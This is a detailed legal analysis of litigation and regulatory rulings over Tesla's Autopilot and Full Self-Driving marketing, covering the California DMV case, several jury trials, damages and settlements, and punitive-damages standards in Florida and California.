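Some disclaimers strengthen the claim they are supposed to limit. According to Judge Lin's order, Tesla suggested in its promotional materials that full self-driving had to wait for validation and regulatory approval. A buyer who read this would learn that the car could not yet drive itself, but might also conclude that the technology was nearly finished and regulators were holding it up. The buyers had evidence that Tesla had not even applied for the approval it would need in California.

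The label cases were about what people believed when they paid. A warning that appears only after the sale does not help a shopper who has already overpaid, but it may help Tesla in a crash case, because the driver saw it before the crash.

### California's case against the two names

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state. It began investigating Tesla's advertising in 2021 and filed formal accusations against Tesla's two licences in July 2022. The agency's press releases give November 2023 as the date of the accusations, perhaps because it revised them then. The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", which Tesla had used on its website since at least May 2021, and to a sentence describing a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

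Tesla warned that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous", as quoted in the trade magazine F&I and Showroom. Unlike the manual, this disclaimer was on the website, where a buyer could read it before paying.

Tesla's first defence was that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016 and had done nothing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). Tesla also claimed that the case violated its right to free speech. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers argued that its many disclosures kept the statements from being misleading, and that "capability" was a promise about future software, not a description of what the car could already do, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). Administrative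 Law Judge Juliet Cox refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence.

An administrative law judge hears disputes between government agencies and the people or companies they regulate. The judge hears evidence and reviews both sides' written arguments without a jury, as Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* explains. Cox held the hearing from July 21 to 25, 2025, while the Benavides jury was hearing evidence in Miami. Tesla objected that it had a constitutional right to a jury, according to the Daily Journal's *Tesla says 7th Amendment bans DMV trial over Autopilot advertising* (2025), and repeated its free-speech argument.

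Cox issued her proposed decision on November 20, 2025, and found both names misleading, though for different reasons, according to Electrek's *FSD false advertising case*. She called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take the name literally. It also said the sentence about trips with no action required described its plans, but Cox pointed out that the sentence was in the present tense.

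The judge placed "Autopilot" in a "long but unlawful tradition" of companies using ambiguous words to mislead people while keeping the ability to deny it, though she did not find the name plainly false. She thought a reasonable person could believe that a car on Autopilot did not need constant, undivided attention. Daily Dot's *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags "autopilot" as misleading* also reports her findings about what a reasonable consumer would probably believe.

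Cox found a violation, rejecting Tesla's argument that its disclosures had corrected any misleading impression the names gave. The ruling on "Full Self-Driving" is what the snack case would suggest, but the ruling on "Autopilot" is harder to reconcile with the shampoo case, in which accurate small print settled the meaning of an ambiguous phrase. One explanation is that Cox had surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing, whereas the Ninth Circuit was ruling on a shopper's allegations. Tesla's own polling expert found that about a third of buyers were at least partly confused by the names, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla on this subject, but Tesla would find it hard to dismiss a result from its own witness.

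The purpose of the case may also matter. A shopper who sues wants money because a company misled her, while the DMV was deciding whether a licence holder should keep using a word. If a misunderstanding could kill someone, an agency has good reason to act before it does. Tesla complained that "not one single customer" had come forward with a problem, according to KTVU's *Tesla faces possible sales ban in California over 'misleading' Autopilot marketing*. That is a fair point about how much harm the names did, but it is weak evidence of what they meant to people, which surveys measure more directly.

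Cox proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. She rejected financial restitution because no measurable loss had been established. The California DMV adopted her findings on December 16, 2025, but softened the penalty (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension, which would have halted production at Tesla's Fremont factory, and gave the company 60 days to deal with its use of "Autopilot" before its sales licence could be suspended.

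Tesla had already replaced "Full Self-Driving Capability" with "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". InsideEVs' *Now We Know Why Tesla Killed Autopilot* linked the removal of Autosteer from new cars to the California DMV's ruling. The agency's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed on February 17 that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

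Four days before that announcement, Tesla had sued the agency. It asked the Los Angeles County Superior Court to vacate the order, Konnath (2026) reported in *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*. Tesla argued that the DMV had never proved that consumers were actually confused about whether the cars were safe without a human driver, and it repeated its complaint about the agency's long delay. The case, number 26STCP00629 according to heise online's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, appears to be pending. In such cases, a judge considers whether the agency gave the company a fair hearing and whether the evidence supports its findings. Tesla has already changed its marketing, so the main benefit of winning would be to remove a finding that others suing the company would like to use.

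### The naming statute, and what a crash victim can do with it

While the DMV's case was under way, California's legislature passed a law on how companies name and describe Level 2 features, Section 24011.5 of the Vehicle Code, which took effect in January 2023. When a company delivers a new car with such a feature, or adds one by a software update, it must give the owner a notice that names the feature and clearly describes what it can and cannot do. The company must not name or market the feature in a way that would make a reasonable person believe that the car is autonomous, or that the feature can do something it can't. Breaking this rule counts as misleading advertising under the law that governs the company's licence.

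The statute addresses the conflict between warnings and marketing more directly than any court has. It requires a company to provide both an accurate notice and an accurate name, so an accurate notice does not excuse a misleading name. A company could still argue about what a reasonable person would believe, and cite the notice as part of what that person would know.

The statute gives a family no compensation by itself, but it could support a negligence claim. California courts presume that a defendant was negligent if it broke a law, the violation caused the harm, the harm was of the kind the law was meant to prevent, and the victim was one of the people it was meant to protect. Tesla would argue that the naming rule is meant to protect buyers from paying for something they don't get, not to protect pedestrians. But when the DMV closed its case, it said that companies that make false claims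 about their vehicles "endanger lives", which helps the family. Causation is harder to prove, because the family would have to show that the unlawful name, rather than boredom or a ringing phone, led the driver to stop paying attention.

The family might also ask a court to bar Tesla from disputing again the DMV's finding that the names were misleading. California courts sometimes hold a company to an agency's findings if the agency held a hearing much like a trial, the company had a fair chance to contest the same issue, and the decision is final. Tesla's pending lawsuit is a good reason to say that the DMV's decision is not final. Tesla would also object that it had no jury in the DMV case. Even if the family succeeded, it would still have to prove the rest of its claim.

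Showing jurors the decision as ordinary evidence would also be difficult. In *Love v. Wolf*, the California Court of Appeal said the trial judge should not have admitted parts of a Senate hearing about Chloromycetin. An official document can contain statements that the rules of evidence exclude, and a senator's criticisms in effect gave the plaintiff another advocate. Jurors might give an administrative judge's opinion of Tesla even more weight. Calling the DMV's survey experts as witnesses would be safer, since Tesla could cross-examine them.

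The finding is also of limited use because it concerned marketing from May 2021 onwards, two years after the Key Largo crash, and applied California law. It could not show what Tesla knew in 2019, and a Florida judge would have little reason to admit it. A Californian hurt in 2024 by a driver using Autopilot would have a much better argument for using it.

### How the rulings compare

The table covers the main rulings in which Tesla's warnings conflicted with its marketing. It leaves out the buyers' class action because the Ninth Circuit did not rule on the merits in that case, as Claims Journal noted.

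| Ruling and court | Stage | Who decided | Standard | How the disclaimers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mendoza, federal court in California, May 2025 | Before trial, on the written allegations | One judge | The family's allegations taken as true | Left for later | Fraud claim over the name continued |
| Benavides, federal court in Florida, June 2025 | Summary judgment | One judge | Whether a reasonable jury could find for the plaintiffs | Not enough to end the case | Design and warning claims went to trial |
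| Benavides, same court, August 2025 | Trial | Jury | More likely than not; clear and convincing evidence for punitive damages | Did not clear Tesla | Tesla 33 percent responsible |
| Banner, Florida appeal court, 2025 | Before trial, on whether the family could seek punitive damages | Appeal judges | Whether a jury could find clear and convincing evidence | Strongly in Tesla's favour | No punitive damages claim |
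| Investors' case, Ninth Circuit, December 2025 | Before trial, on the written allegations | Three judges | Facts creating a strong inference of fraud | In Tesla's favour | Dismissal upheld |
| California DMV, December 2025 | After a five-day hearing | Administrative law judge, then the agency | Probably more likely than not, the usual standard for a car dealer's licence | Did not cure either name | Violation of state law |

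The stage of the case explains some of these results. Judges let the Mendoza and Benavides claims continue partly because they had to view the facts in the plaintiffs' favour, so neither ruling proves that a disclaimer is worthless. But the investors lost at the same early stage where the Mendoza family won, and the DMV won after a full hearing.

Tesla's warnings helped it most in Banner's case and the investors' case, where the other side had to meet a higher standard of proof. Tesla lost the DMV case despite its warnings, and the jury in Benavides, the Key Largo crash case, found it liable under the ordinary standard. As an exception to the pattern, that jury also awarded punitive damages under the higher standard after hearing about the warnings.

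Strong disclaimers probably tend to carry more weight under higher legal standards, such as those for punitive damages and securities fraud, because these depend on how badly the company behaved. A company that repeatedly tells drivers to pay attention does not look like it is trying to make them stop. The same warning is weaker evidence of what drivers believed. In the DMV case, and in deciding ordinary liability in the Key Largo case, Tesla's intentions mattered much less than the effect of its words and design.

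Whether a disclaimer came before the purchase matters less than the label cases might suggest. Tesla's website disclaimer was available to buyers in advance, and the DMV still won. In a crash case, it is more useful to look at the warnings the driver received before the crash, and McGee had heard dozens. The time of purchase would matter far more to a buyer who wanted a refund.

Specific wording seems to matter. The agreement in Banner's car ruled out using the software around cross-traffic, the danger that killed him, while the messages on McGee's screen that Judge Bloom found inadequate were much more general. But even a specific warning may not be enough. In *Love v. Wolf*, Parke-Davis had told doctors exactly when not to use its drug, and the judges still thought that its salesmen could have cancelled out the warning.

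A disclaimer should also work better if it reaches the person who saw the claim. McGee's case partly supports this, because Tesla put its most detailed warnings in a manual he never opened. But Wolf had received both the warning and the sales talk, and Tesla's website showed the disclaimer in the same place as the names, which Cox still found misleading. Seeing a warning does not help people much if the marketing makes it sound like a formality.

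Six rulings about one company are not enough to clearly distinguish these explanations, especially since several of the differences occur together. Tesla's current name for the software, "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)", will be a better test. Buyers see the qualification alongside the claim before they purchase, as with the asterisk on the baby wipes. But the qualification is very general and contradicts the words before it. A driver could know that he was supposed to supervise the car without knowing which mistakes to watch for.

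## What happened when juries heard these cases?

Between April 2023 and August 2025, juries decided three lawsuits over Autopilot crashes. Tesla won two in California and lost the third, over the Key Largo crash, in Florida. The loss does not show that jurors had turned against the company, because the three juries were deciding different legal questions about different kinds of victim. Tesla's marketing had little bearing on the California verdicts.

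### Tesla's two wins in California

In 2019 Justine Hsu was driving her Model S on Autopilot on a Los Angeles street when the car swerved into a curb. The airbag went off and, according to her lawsuit, broke her jaw. She sought more than $3 million, blaming the design of Autopilot and the airbag and accusing Tesla of hiding facts from her. Tesla said its manual told owners not to use Autopilot on city streets. In April 2023 the jury awarded her nothing. It found that the airbag had not failed to perform safely and that Tesla had not intentionally hidden facts from her.

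Jurors said afterwards that they blamed driver distraction because Tesla had warned drivers about the system, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Wins First U.S. Jury Trial Involving Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury's finding on concealment, the closest it came to the marketing argument, fits that explanation, since jurors who think a company gave a clear warning are unlikely to think it hid the danger. Hsu was also in a weak position to challenge the warning because she was the driver and was doing what the manual told her not to do.

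The Riverside County trial concerned a 2019 crash that killed Micah Lee. His Model 3 veered off a highway east of Los Angeles at 65 mph, hit a palm tree and caught fire. His two passengers, one of them an eight-year-old boy, were seriously injured. The passengers said that Autopilot had suddenly steered the car off the road, and that Tesla knew the system was defective when it sold the car. They asked for $400 million plus punitive damages. Tesla replied that Lee had drunk alcohol before driving and that it was unclear whether Autopilot was on.

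The passengers' lawyer, Jonathan Michaels, told jurors that Lee had paid $6,000 for Tesla's "Full Self-Driving Capability" package while the software was still in beta. But the jurors only had to decide whether a manufacturing defect had affected the steering, and Tesla's advertising could not show whether the car had left the factory different from its design. In October 2023, after four days of deliberation, they found no such defect.

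The jury voted 9 to 3. A California civil verdict requires nine of twelve jurors to agree, so one more dissenter would have prevented a verdict. Michaels said the long deliberation "casts a shadow of uncertainty" over the result. That is a fair point about the steering, but the length of deliberation is not evidence of how jurors would have judged the marketing.

Lee's passengers were not to blame for the crash, but they still lost. Innocent victims have an advantage when a jury divides up the fault, but they must first prove a defect.

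Musk responded to the verdict by writing on X that Autopilot would "almost certainly" have saved Lee if it had been on. He seems to assume it was off, though Tesla had said only that this was unclear. The post is also another broad safety claim of the kind that plaintiffs' lawyers like to show juries in later cases.

### What jurors heard in Miami

The Benavides trial opened on July 14, 2025. The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash* reports that the jury had eight members. A federal jury must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, so the plaintiffs needed all eight jurors, whereas Michaels had needed nine of twelve.

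Judge Bloom had sent two claims to trial, design defect and failure to warn. The plaintiffs argued that the design was defective because Autopilot could be used on roads it was not built for, it did too little to keep McGee attentive, and the car neither braked nor warned him before it hit the Tahoe. They used the marketing, which was not a separate claim, to explain why an ordinary driver would have expected better and why the danger was not obvious.

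Two experts presented most of the technical case against Tesla. Alan Moore, an engineer, spoke mainly about design changes that he thought would have prevented the crash. Mary Cummings, a professor at George Mason University who had worked for the federal car-safety regulator, explained how drivers come to trust automation and compared Tesla's claims with what its cars did. Cases of Note (2025) reports that jurors also heard expert criticism of Tesla's safety statistics.

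In its opening statement, Tesla challenged the plaintiffs to name any car that could have stopped at that intersection. According to Tesla, they never tried, and one of their own experts accepted that no Level 2 car in 2019 could have stopped at the stop sign by itself. Moore also volunteered on the stand that he drives a Model S and considers it the best car he has ever had.

The challenge was a good answer to the complaint about braking, but it did not answer the other two. A car that does not allow Autosteer on Card Sound Road, or that locks out a driver with 23 strikeouts, does not need to be able to stop for a parked SUV.

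Tesla's car had detected the Tahoe and done nothing. Tesla also said that the detection came from "shadow mode", background software that collected data for future features and could not brake or steer. If the software was that experimental, acting on its detections might have made cars brake for things that were not there. Jurors could accept all of this and still think that an ordinary buyer would expect a warning from a car that had detected an obstacle.

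McGee gave the plaintiffs their most useful testimony about trust. "I trusted the technology too much," he told the jury (Condon and Fischer, 2025, *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash*). He had believed that the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. Tesla could point out that he also accepted responsibility for driving and agreed that he would not have crashed if he had been watching. Both parts of his testimony are believable, and the division of blame is consistent with jurors having believed both.

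In his closing argument, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, conceded that McGee had been negligent but attacked the name Autopilot. "Words matter," he said, arguing that a company that plays fast and loose with words does the same with facts. He told jurors that other carmakers use terms such as "driver assist" and "copilot" so that people will not rely on the technology too much.

That comparison fits poorly with his own evidence. McGee had testified that he thought of Autopilot as a "copilot" and still expected it to prevent a crash, so a milder name might have made no difference to him. Schreiber's stronger argument was that the word "Autopilot" promises more than lane-keeping and speed control.

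According to Tesla, the plaintiffs also used their closing argument to accuse Musk of promoting Autopilot as the safest system on earth while knowing that drivers were misusing it. Judge Bloom had admitted many of his remarks as evidence of what consumers expected. But at one point she called the plaintiffs "misleading" and "manipulative" for taking his statements out of context, according to Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025).

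### The dispute over the crash data

Trust in Tesla also came up over the data and video that the car had recorded just before the crash. The plaintiffs' lawyers said Tesla had either hidden or lost them. Tesla had repeatedly denied having them until a forensic expert working for the plaintiffs found them. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there.

Without the data, the plaintiffs could not have shown that the car had detected the Tahoe and the end of the road, and the jury would have had little more than McGee's memory of the last few seconds. According to Tesla's post-trial motion, the plaintiffs' experts accepted that nobody had deleted or corrupted the relevant data. The plaintiffs therefore had the evidence they needed by the time of the trial, and the remaining argument was about why they had needed to work so hard to get it.

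The plaintiffs called three witnesses to testify only about Tesla's handling of evidence. The motion says Judge Bloom had already rejected the accusation that Tesla withheld or destroyed evidence in bad faith, and that after they testified she ruled that the issue could not support punitive damages. But she refused to declare a mistrial or tell jurors to disregard the evidence, and she let the plaintiffs argue in closing that Tesla's conduct showed "consciousness of guilt", a criminal-law term for behaviour that suggests a person knows he did wrong.

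Tesla's objection to this is strong. A strict-liability claim depends on whether the car was defective, and a company's behaviour after a crash cannot change how it designed the car. The plaintiffs' best answer is that a company is more likely to hide data it thinks will show a defect. That inference is weak if the judge has already found no bad faith, and the phrase "consciousness of guilt" encourages jurors to think about punishment.

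The dispute also makes it harder to judge how much the marketing mattered. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla exaggerated in its marketing before the crash and concealed data afterwards, and jurors who believed the second claim might have been readier to believe the first. Cummings said on a Bloomberg podcast a few days after the verdict that she thought jurors had awarded punitive damages because Tesla covered up much of its data. This is an informed guess by a witness for the winning side, who watched the jurors while she testified but was not in the room when they deliberated.

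### Was McGee the only cause?

Tesla's main defence was that McGee alone caused the crash. If the jury had agreed, Tesla would have owed nothing, even for a defective car.

Tesla's lead trial lawyer, Joel Smith, pointed out to jurors that McGee had driven through the same intersection 30 or 40 times without crashing. Smith argued that the difference on the night of the crash was the phone. "The cause is that he dropped his cellphone," he said.

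This explains why the crash happened that night and not on another, but it does not show that the phone was the only cause. On the earlier trips McGee was watching the road and braked himself, so any weakness in the driver monitoring would not have mattered.

Under Florida law an event can have more than one legal cause, and a defect qualifies if it contributed substantially to the harm. After the verdict, Tesla argued that McGee's conduct was too extreme for that rule to apply. It cited *DZE Corp v. Vickers* (2020), in which a Florida appeals court refused to let a jury hold a manufacturer responsible when someone had intentionally misused its product, and *Kroon v. Beech Aircraft* (1980), in which a federal appeals court blamed a plane crash on the pilot's careless preflight check rather than the aircraft's design.

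The *Kroon* comparison has some force because McGee also neglected a basic duty as an operator. But the Key Largo plaintiffs said the design encouraged that neglect by letting him return to Autopilot minutes after each lockout. *DZE* is a weaker comparison because, although McGee was speeding on purpose, he dropped the phone by accident and the car allowed Autosteer on that road.

On August 1, 2025, after about seven hours of deliberation, the jury found that Tesla had sold a car "with a defect that was a legal cause of damage", as quoted by Cases of Note. It also found that McGee's negligence was a legal cause, and assigned 67 percent of the fault to him and 33 percent to Tesla.

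The percentages measure each side's share of responsibility, not the jurors' estimate of the chance that the car was to blame. Tesla argued in its motion that even if it deserved some of the fault, McGee's share should have been much closer to 100 percent. Each percentage point shifted from Tesla to McGee would have saved the company $1.29 million in compensation. Judge Bloom left the division unchanged.

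### From $129 million to $42.57 million

The jury valued the harm to the victims at $129 million before it took fault into account. Hanson Bridgett, citing the verdict form, says the jury awarded $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents for their pain and suffering and $70 million to Angulo. Singleton Schreiber, the plaintiffs' law firm, gives the same split. Some news reports say the money went to Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo, which is slightly misleading. Her sister Neima brought the case for the estate because Florida law has one representative sue on behalf of the surviving relatives.

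Tesla's motion lists the mother's award as $35 million, which leaves $24 million of the parents' award for the father. The last column shows 33 percent of each amount.

| Who the award is for | What the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for | What the jury set | Tesla's 33 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benavides Leon's mother | $30 million | $35 million | $11.55 million |
| Benavides Leon's father | $25 million | $24 million | $7.92 million |
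| Dillon Angulo | $54 million | $70 million | $23.10 million |
| Total | $109 million | $129 million | $42.57 million |

Adding the $200 million in punitive damages, all against Tesla, makes $242.57 million, so some reports put the figure at $242 million and others at $243 million.

The other 67 percent of the compensation comes to $86.43 million. Reuters (2025) noted that McGee was not a defendant in the trial and will not pay it. The plaintiffs keep whatever he paid in his separate settlement, but they cannot collect his share from Tesla, because Florida generally makes each party pay only for its own fault. Tesla would have owed about the same compensation in California, where defendants also pay only their own share of damages for pain and grief, because the whole $129 million was of that kind. For medical bills and lost earnings, a California family could usually collect the full amount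 from any one defendant at fault.

Tesla called the compensation excessive and asked Judge Bloom to cut the total to $69 million, mostly by reducing Angulo's award to $15 million. Its lawyers compared him with a plane-crash victim who received $13.5 million in today's money for much worse spinal injuries. Angulo has a brain injury, chronic pain and post-traumatic stress, and walked into court with a limp. Tesla said he can still walk and drive, and that his own expert said he would have a good life.

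Tesla also argued that the jury must have acted on emotion because it awarded $20 million more than the plaintiffs' lawyers asked for. The increase for Angulo was large, but the jury gave the father $1 million less than he asked for, which seems inconsistent with Tesla's argument. Judge Bloom refused to reduce the awards.

### Why a bystander changes the result

Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* points out that most people killed in Autopilot crashes are the drivers. In most states, a driver the jury found 67 percent at fault would collect nothing.

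Suppose McGee had died instead, his family had sued, and the jury had divided the blame the same way. Florida would have let the family recover 33 percent of its losses for a 2019 crash. For a crash today, the family would get nothing, because the state changed its law in 2023. California would still allow 33 percent. A bystander's family recovers Tesla's 33 percent in all of these situations, because the bystander was not at fault.

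When a driver's family sues, each warning the driver ignored weakens their claim, and in many states enough ignored warnings will end it. In a bystander's lawsuit, ignored warnings instead shift part of the damages from the carmaker to the driver. The carmaker owes nothing only if jurors find no defect or decide that the driver was the sole cause.

This probably explains part of the contrast with Hsu's case. Her jurors blamed the driver and Tesla won, whereas the Miami jurors mostly blamed the driver but Tesla still owed $42.57 million in compensation. Who was hurt doesn't fully explain the different results, because the Miami jury also heard about McGee's 23 strikeouts, earlier crashes and the missing data.

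### Did the marketing persuade the Miami jury?

Nobody can tell from the verdict. The jurors decided whether the car had a defect that was a legal cause of damage, without recording which of the plaintiffs' theories they accepted. They could have found for the plaintiffs in several ways:

- They might have decided that Tesla's name and advertising led ordinary drivers to expect a car that would brake or sound an alert.
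- They might have thought that the danger of weak driver monitoring outweighed its benefits, whatever Tesla had called the system.
- They might have found Tesla's warnings inadequate because its publicity hid the danger, or simply because the warnings were hard to find.

Jurors can reach the same answer for different reasons, and the marketing may have mattered to only some of the eight.

Commentators have nevertheless offered explanations for the verdict. The Indiana Lawyer wrote that jurors blamed the technology for enabling McGee to look away and for not warning him that the road was ending. Singleton Schreiber's summary says that the jury faulted Tesla for allowing Autopilot on unsuitable roads and for monitoring drivers poorly. Hanson Bridgett says that the jury agreed with the plaintiffs, whose case it describes as being about both exaggerated capabilities and a car that failed to brake.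 All three explanations fit the verdict, so the verdict doesn't confirm any of them.

There is some indirect evidence that the marketing mattered to jurors. The plaintiffs spent a large part of the trial on Musk and the name "Autopilot", and experienced lawyers do not usually devote their closing argument to a point they think jurors will ignore. But the jurors also heard three weeks of evidence about engineering, and McGee had never heard Musk's statements. A reasonable guess is that the marketing helped jurors see McGee's trust as understandable, and that the strikeouts did more to show that Tesla should have acted.

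A judge can remove this uncertainty by asking jurors a separate question about each theory. The answers would also be useful on appeal, because Tesla has argued that one unsupported theory is enough for a new trial. If the form had shown that jurors accepted both the monitoring and braking theories, losing one on appeal would have mattered less. Plaintiffs may still prefer a single question, because all the jurors have to agree on each additional answer.

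### Settlements before and after the verdict

Tesla has avoided a jury in most of the other cases. Four settlements are relevant because marketing or the software's name was part of the dispute or closely related to it.

| Case | Who died | When it settled | What a jury might have decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang, California | The driver | April 2024, just before trial | Whether Musk's recorded claims shaped what consumers expected |
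| Maldonado, California | A 15-year-old in another car | September 2025, about a month before trial | Whether a bystander's family could win on fraud |
| Story, Arizona | A pedestrian | By late June 2026 | Whether Full Self-Driving was defective |
| Mendoza, California | The driver | September 2026, less than two months before trial | Whether the name "Autopilot" was fraudulent |

Johna Story's case is the newest kind because it involved Full Self-Driving. In 2023 the 71-year-old got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y using the software hit her at high speed. Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026) describes her death as the first known of a pedestrian linked to Tesla's automation. Her daughter sued Tesla and the driver. *Tesla settles lawsuit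 over fatal pedestrian crash involving Full Self-Driving* (Chen, 2026) reported the settlement on June 27. The terms are secret.

The settlement did not end the federal investigation that followed her death. In 2026, NHTSA escalated it to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage. The agency has found that in the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras until immediately before impact. Tesla said in April that it had changed the cameras on older vehicles to address the problem. The findings could help other plaintiffs argue that the car did not warn the driver that its cameras were impaired. The name "Full Self-Driving" would strengthen that argument, since a driver who takes it literally has less reason to watch for glare.

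Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that Tesla had said the driver in the Mendoza case ignored warnings in the manual and in the car. His family said he thought the car would drive itself. The Key Largo case involved the same conflict between warnings and marketing, but in the Mendoza case the victim was the driver and the crash happened on a highway. A trial would have been a valuable test of how much the bystanders had mattered in Miami.

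A confidential settlement proves very little about who was right. Both sides preferred a guaranteed result to a trial, but the amount could be close to the legal fees or close to the full claim. Courts generally do not let later plaintiffs use a settlement to prove fault. In the Huang case, Tesla asked the court to keep the amount secret, partly because others might treat it as evidence of what the company could owe them.

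The timing of the settlements gives some clues to Tesla's motives. Tesla settled with the Huang family after winning both of its 2023 trials, so fear of losing based on past verdicts cannot fully explain that settlement. A trial would have put Musk's recordings before a jury, and Tesla may have wanted to avoid the publicity as much as the damages. The Maldonado settlement came about seven weeks after the Miami verdict, which may well have made Tesla more cautious. In both Maldonado and Mendoza, however, the company kept fighting for months after judges let the fraud claims proceed, and settled only when a trial was near.

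Settlements also distort the record of verdicts. A company that settles its most dangerous cases and tries the rest should win most of its trials, so Tesla's two wins in California do not show that juries usually side with it. Tesla apparently misjudged the Miami case. Fortune reported that it turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. Its share of the compensatory damages was less than that, so refusing cost it money only because of the punitive damages.

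Lawyers in later cases can still use much of the material from a settled case, such as public rulings and sworn testimony. For example, Ashok Elluswamy's testimony about how Tesla made its 2016 video came from the Huang lawsuit, which never reached a jury.

### What is still pending

The Miami verdict is not final. Judge Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026, and three state attorneys general have since backed Tesla's appeal, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

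After the verdict, Miguel Custodio, a car-crash lawyer who was not involved in the case, predicted that it would "open the floodgates". The lawsuit over the death of Martha Avila, who was killed in her home in Katy, Texas, suggests that families see an opportunity to sue. Her daughter and son-in-law sued Tesla and the driver, Michael Butler, less than a week after the crash on June 19, 2026. They want more than $1 million plus punitive damages, and Stan describes their argument as the one that won in Miami. The sheriff's office found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction and said that Butler was not drunk.

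Avila was standing in her own front room, so a jury would have no reason to blame her. In Texas, as in Florida, jurors would divide the fault between Tesla and the driver, and Tesla would normally pay only its share unless that share was more than half. Butler has an obvious interest in saying that the software was driving, as the other driver did in the Maldonado case.

Avila's family sued before anyone outside Tesla could have studied the car's data. A few weeks later, federal investigators found that Butler had fully pressed the accelerator, Law360 reported, so the family would need to explain why he was relying on Autopilot while doing that. If he pressed the pedal by mistake, they might be able to claim that the car was badly designed because it obeyed him, but the software's name would have little to do with that claim.

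## When can marketing justify punitive damages?

Tesla owes $242.57 million under the Miami judgment, of which $200 million is punitive damages. Unlike compensation, which depends on what the victims lost, punitive damages depend on how badly the company behaved. To win them, a family has to prove much more about what the company's managers knew. Misleading marketing can help prove this, though it helps less in Florida than in California.

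### Florida's manslaughter test

A Florida jury can award punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Under the state's statute, intentional misconduct means the company knew its conduct was wrong, knew injury was highly probable, and went ahead anyway. Gross negligence means conduct so reckless that it amounted to conscious disregard for the safety of the people exposed to it.

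Florida courts apply this strictly to carmakers. In *Chrysler v. Wolmer* (1986), a woman had died in the back seat when her family's car was hit from behind and its fuel tank exploded. The jury awarded $3 million in punitive damages, but the Florida Supreme Court rejected the award. It required "a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter" in designing and marketing the car, and Chrysler's design had passed the government's performance test. The legislature rewrote the punitive damages statute in 1999, but the court has since confirmed the manslaughter comparison.

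"Marketing" in that phrase seems to mean putting the car on sale, so a misleading advertisement does not meet the test by itself. The advertisement helps a family's case if it tends to prove that managers knew drivers would believe it, stop watching the road and get people killed. A fraud claim makes punitive damages easier to seek, because the Florida Supreme Court held in *First Interstate Development v. Ablanedo* (1987) that enough proof of fraud to win compensation also lets a jury consider punitive damages. Neither of the Florida cases against Tesla that reached this question included a fraud claim.

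### California's three grounds

California's Civil Code also requires clear and convincing evidence, but a plaintiff needs to prove only one of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Oppression means subjecting someone to cruel and unjust hardship, which rarely fits a car crash. Fraud means lying about an important fact, or deliberately concealing one, intending to deprive someone of property or legal rights or otherwise injure them.

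Marketing can most easily justify punitive damages on the ground of fraud. If jurors find it highly probable that executives knew a product's name was false and used it to mislead drivers, they have already decided most of what punitive damages require, and they don't also have to compare the company's conduct with manslaughter.

The speaker's rank matters too. In California, a company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed the wrong, authorised it or later approved it. That can be hard to prove when the wrong was an engineer's decision, but not when it was a statement the chief executive made himself.

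However, California generally bars punitive damages in the wrongful-death claim that relatives bring for their own losses. The victim's estate can seek them, but usually only if the victim lived at least briefly after the injury.

A case about another fuel tank suggests that California is also more willing to punish a company for a design. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a Ford Pinto burst into flames after a car hit it from behind. A California appeal court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge had cut from $125 million. The evidence explains part of the difference from *Chrysler*, because Ford's managers knew from crash tests that the tank was dangerous and decided against cheap improvements.

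### Tesla v. Banner

Florida's test decided the dispute over Jeremy Banner's death. Early one morning in March 2019, he was driving his Model 3 on US 441 in Palm Beach County when a semi-truck turned left across the highway, allegedly after running a stop sign. Banner had set the cruise control to 69 mph, 14 above the limit, and then switched on Autosteer. In the last eight seconds before the crash, the car detected no input on the wheel, the brake or the accelerator. The car did not brake, and Banner died instantly under the trailer.

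Banner's estate sued Tesla for strict liability and negligence, and later asked the trial judge for permission to seek punitive damages. Florida plaintiffs must first produce evidence to support such damages. The estate alleged that Tesla knew from government investigations and earlier crashes that Autopilot did not reliably avoid obstacles. It also alleged that, instead of fixing Autopilot, Tesla and Musk made public statements that misled people, including Banner, about how safe and capable it was. According to the estate, they did this to increase profit, gain market share and avoid bankruptcy.

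Tesla answered that Banner was a software engineer who repaired his own cars, and that it had repeatedly told him what Autopilot could not do. He had also declined to buy the "Full Self-Driving Capability" option, which makes it harder to argue that he thought his car could drive itself.

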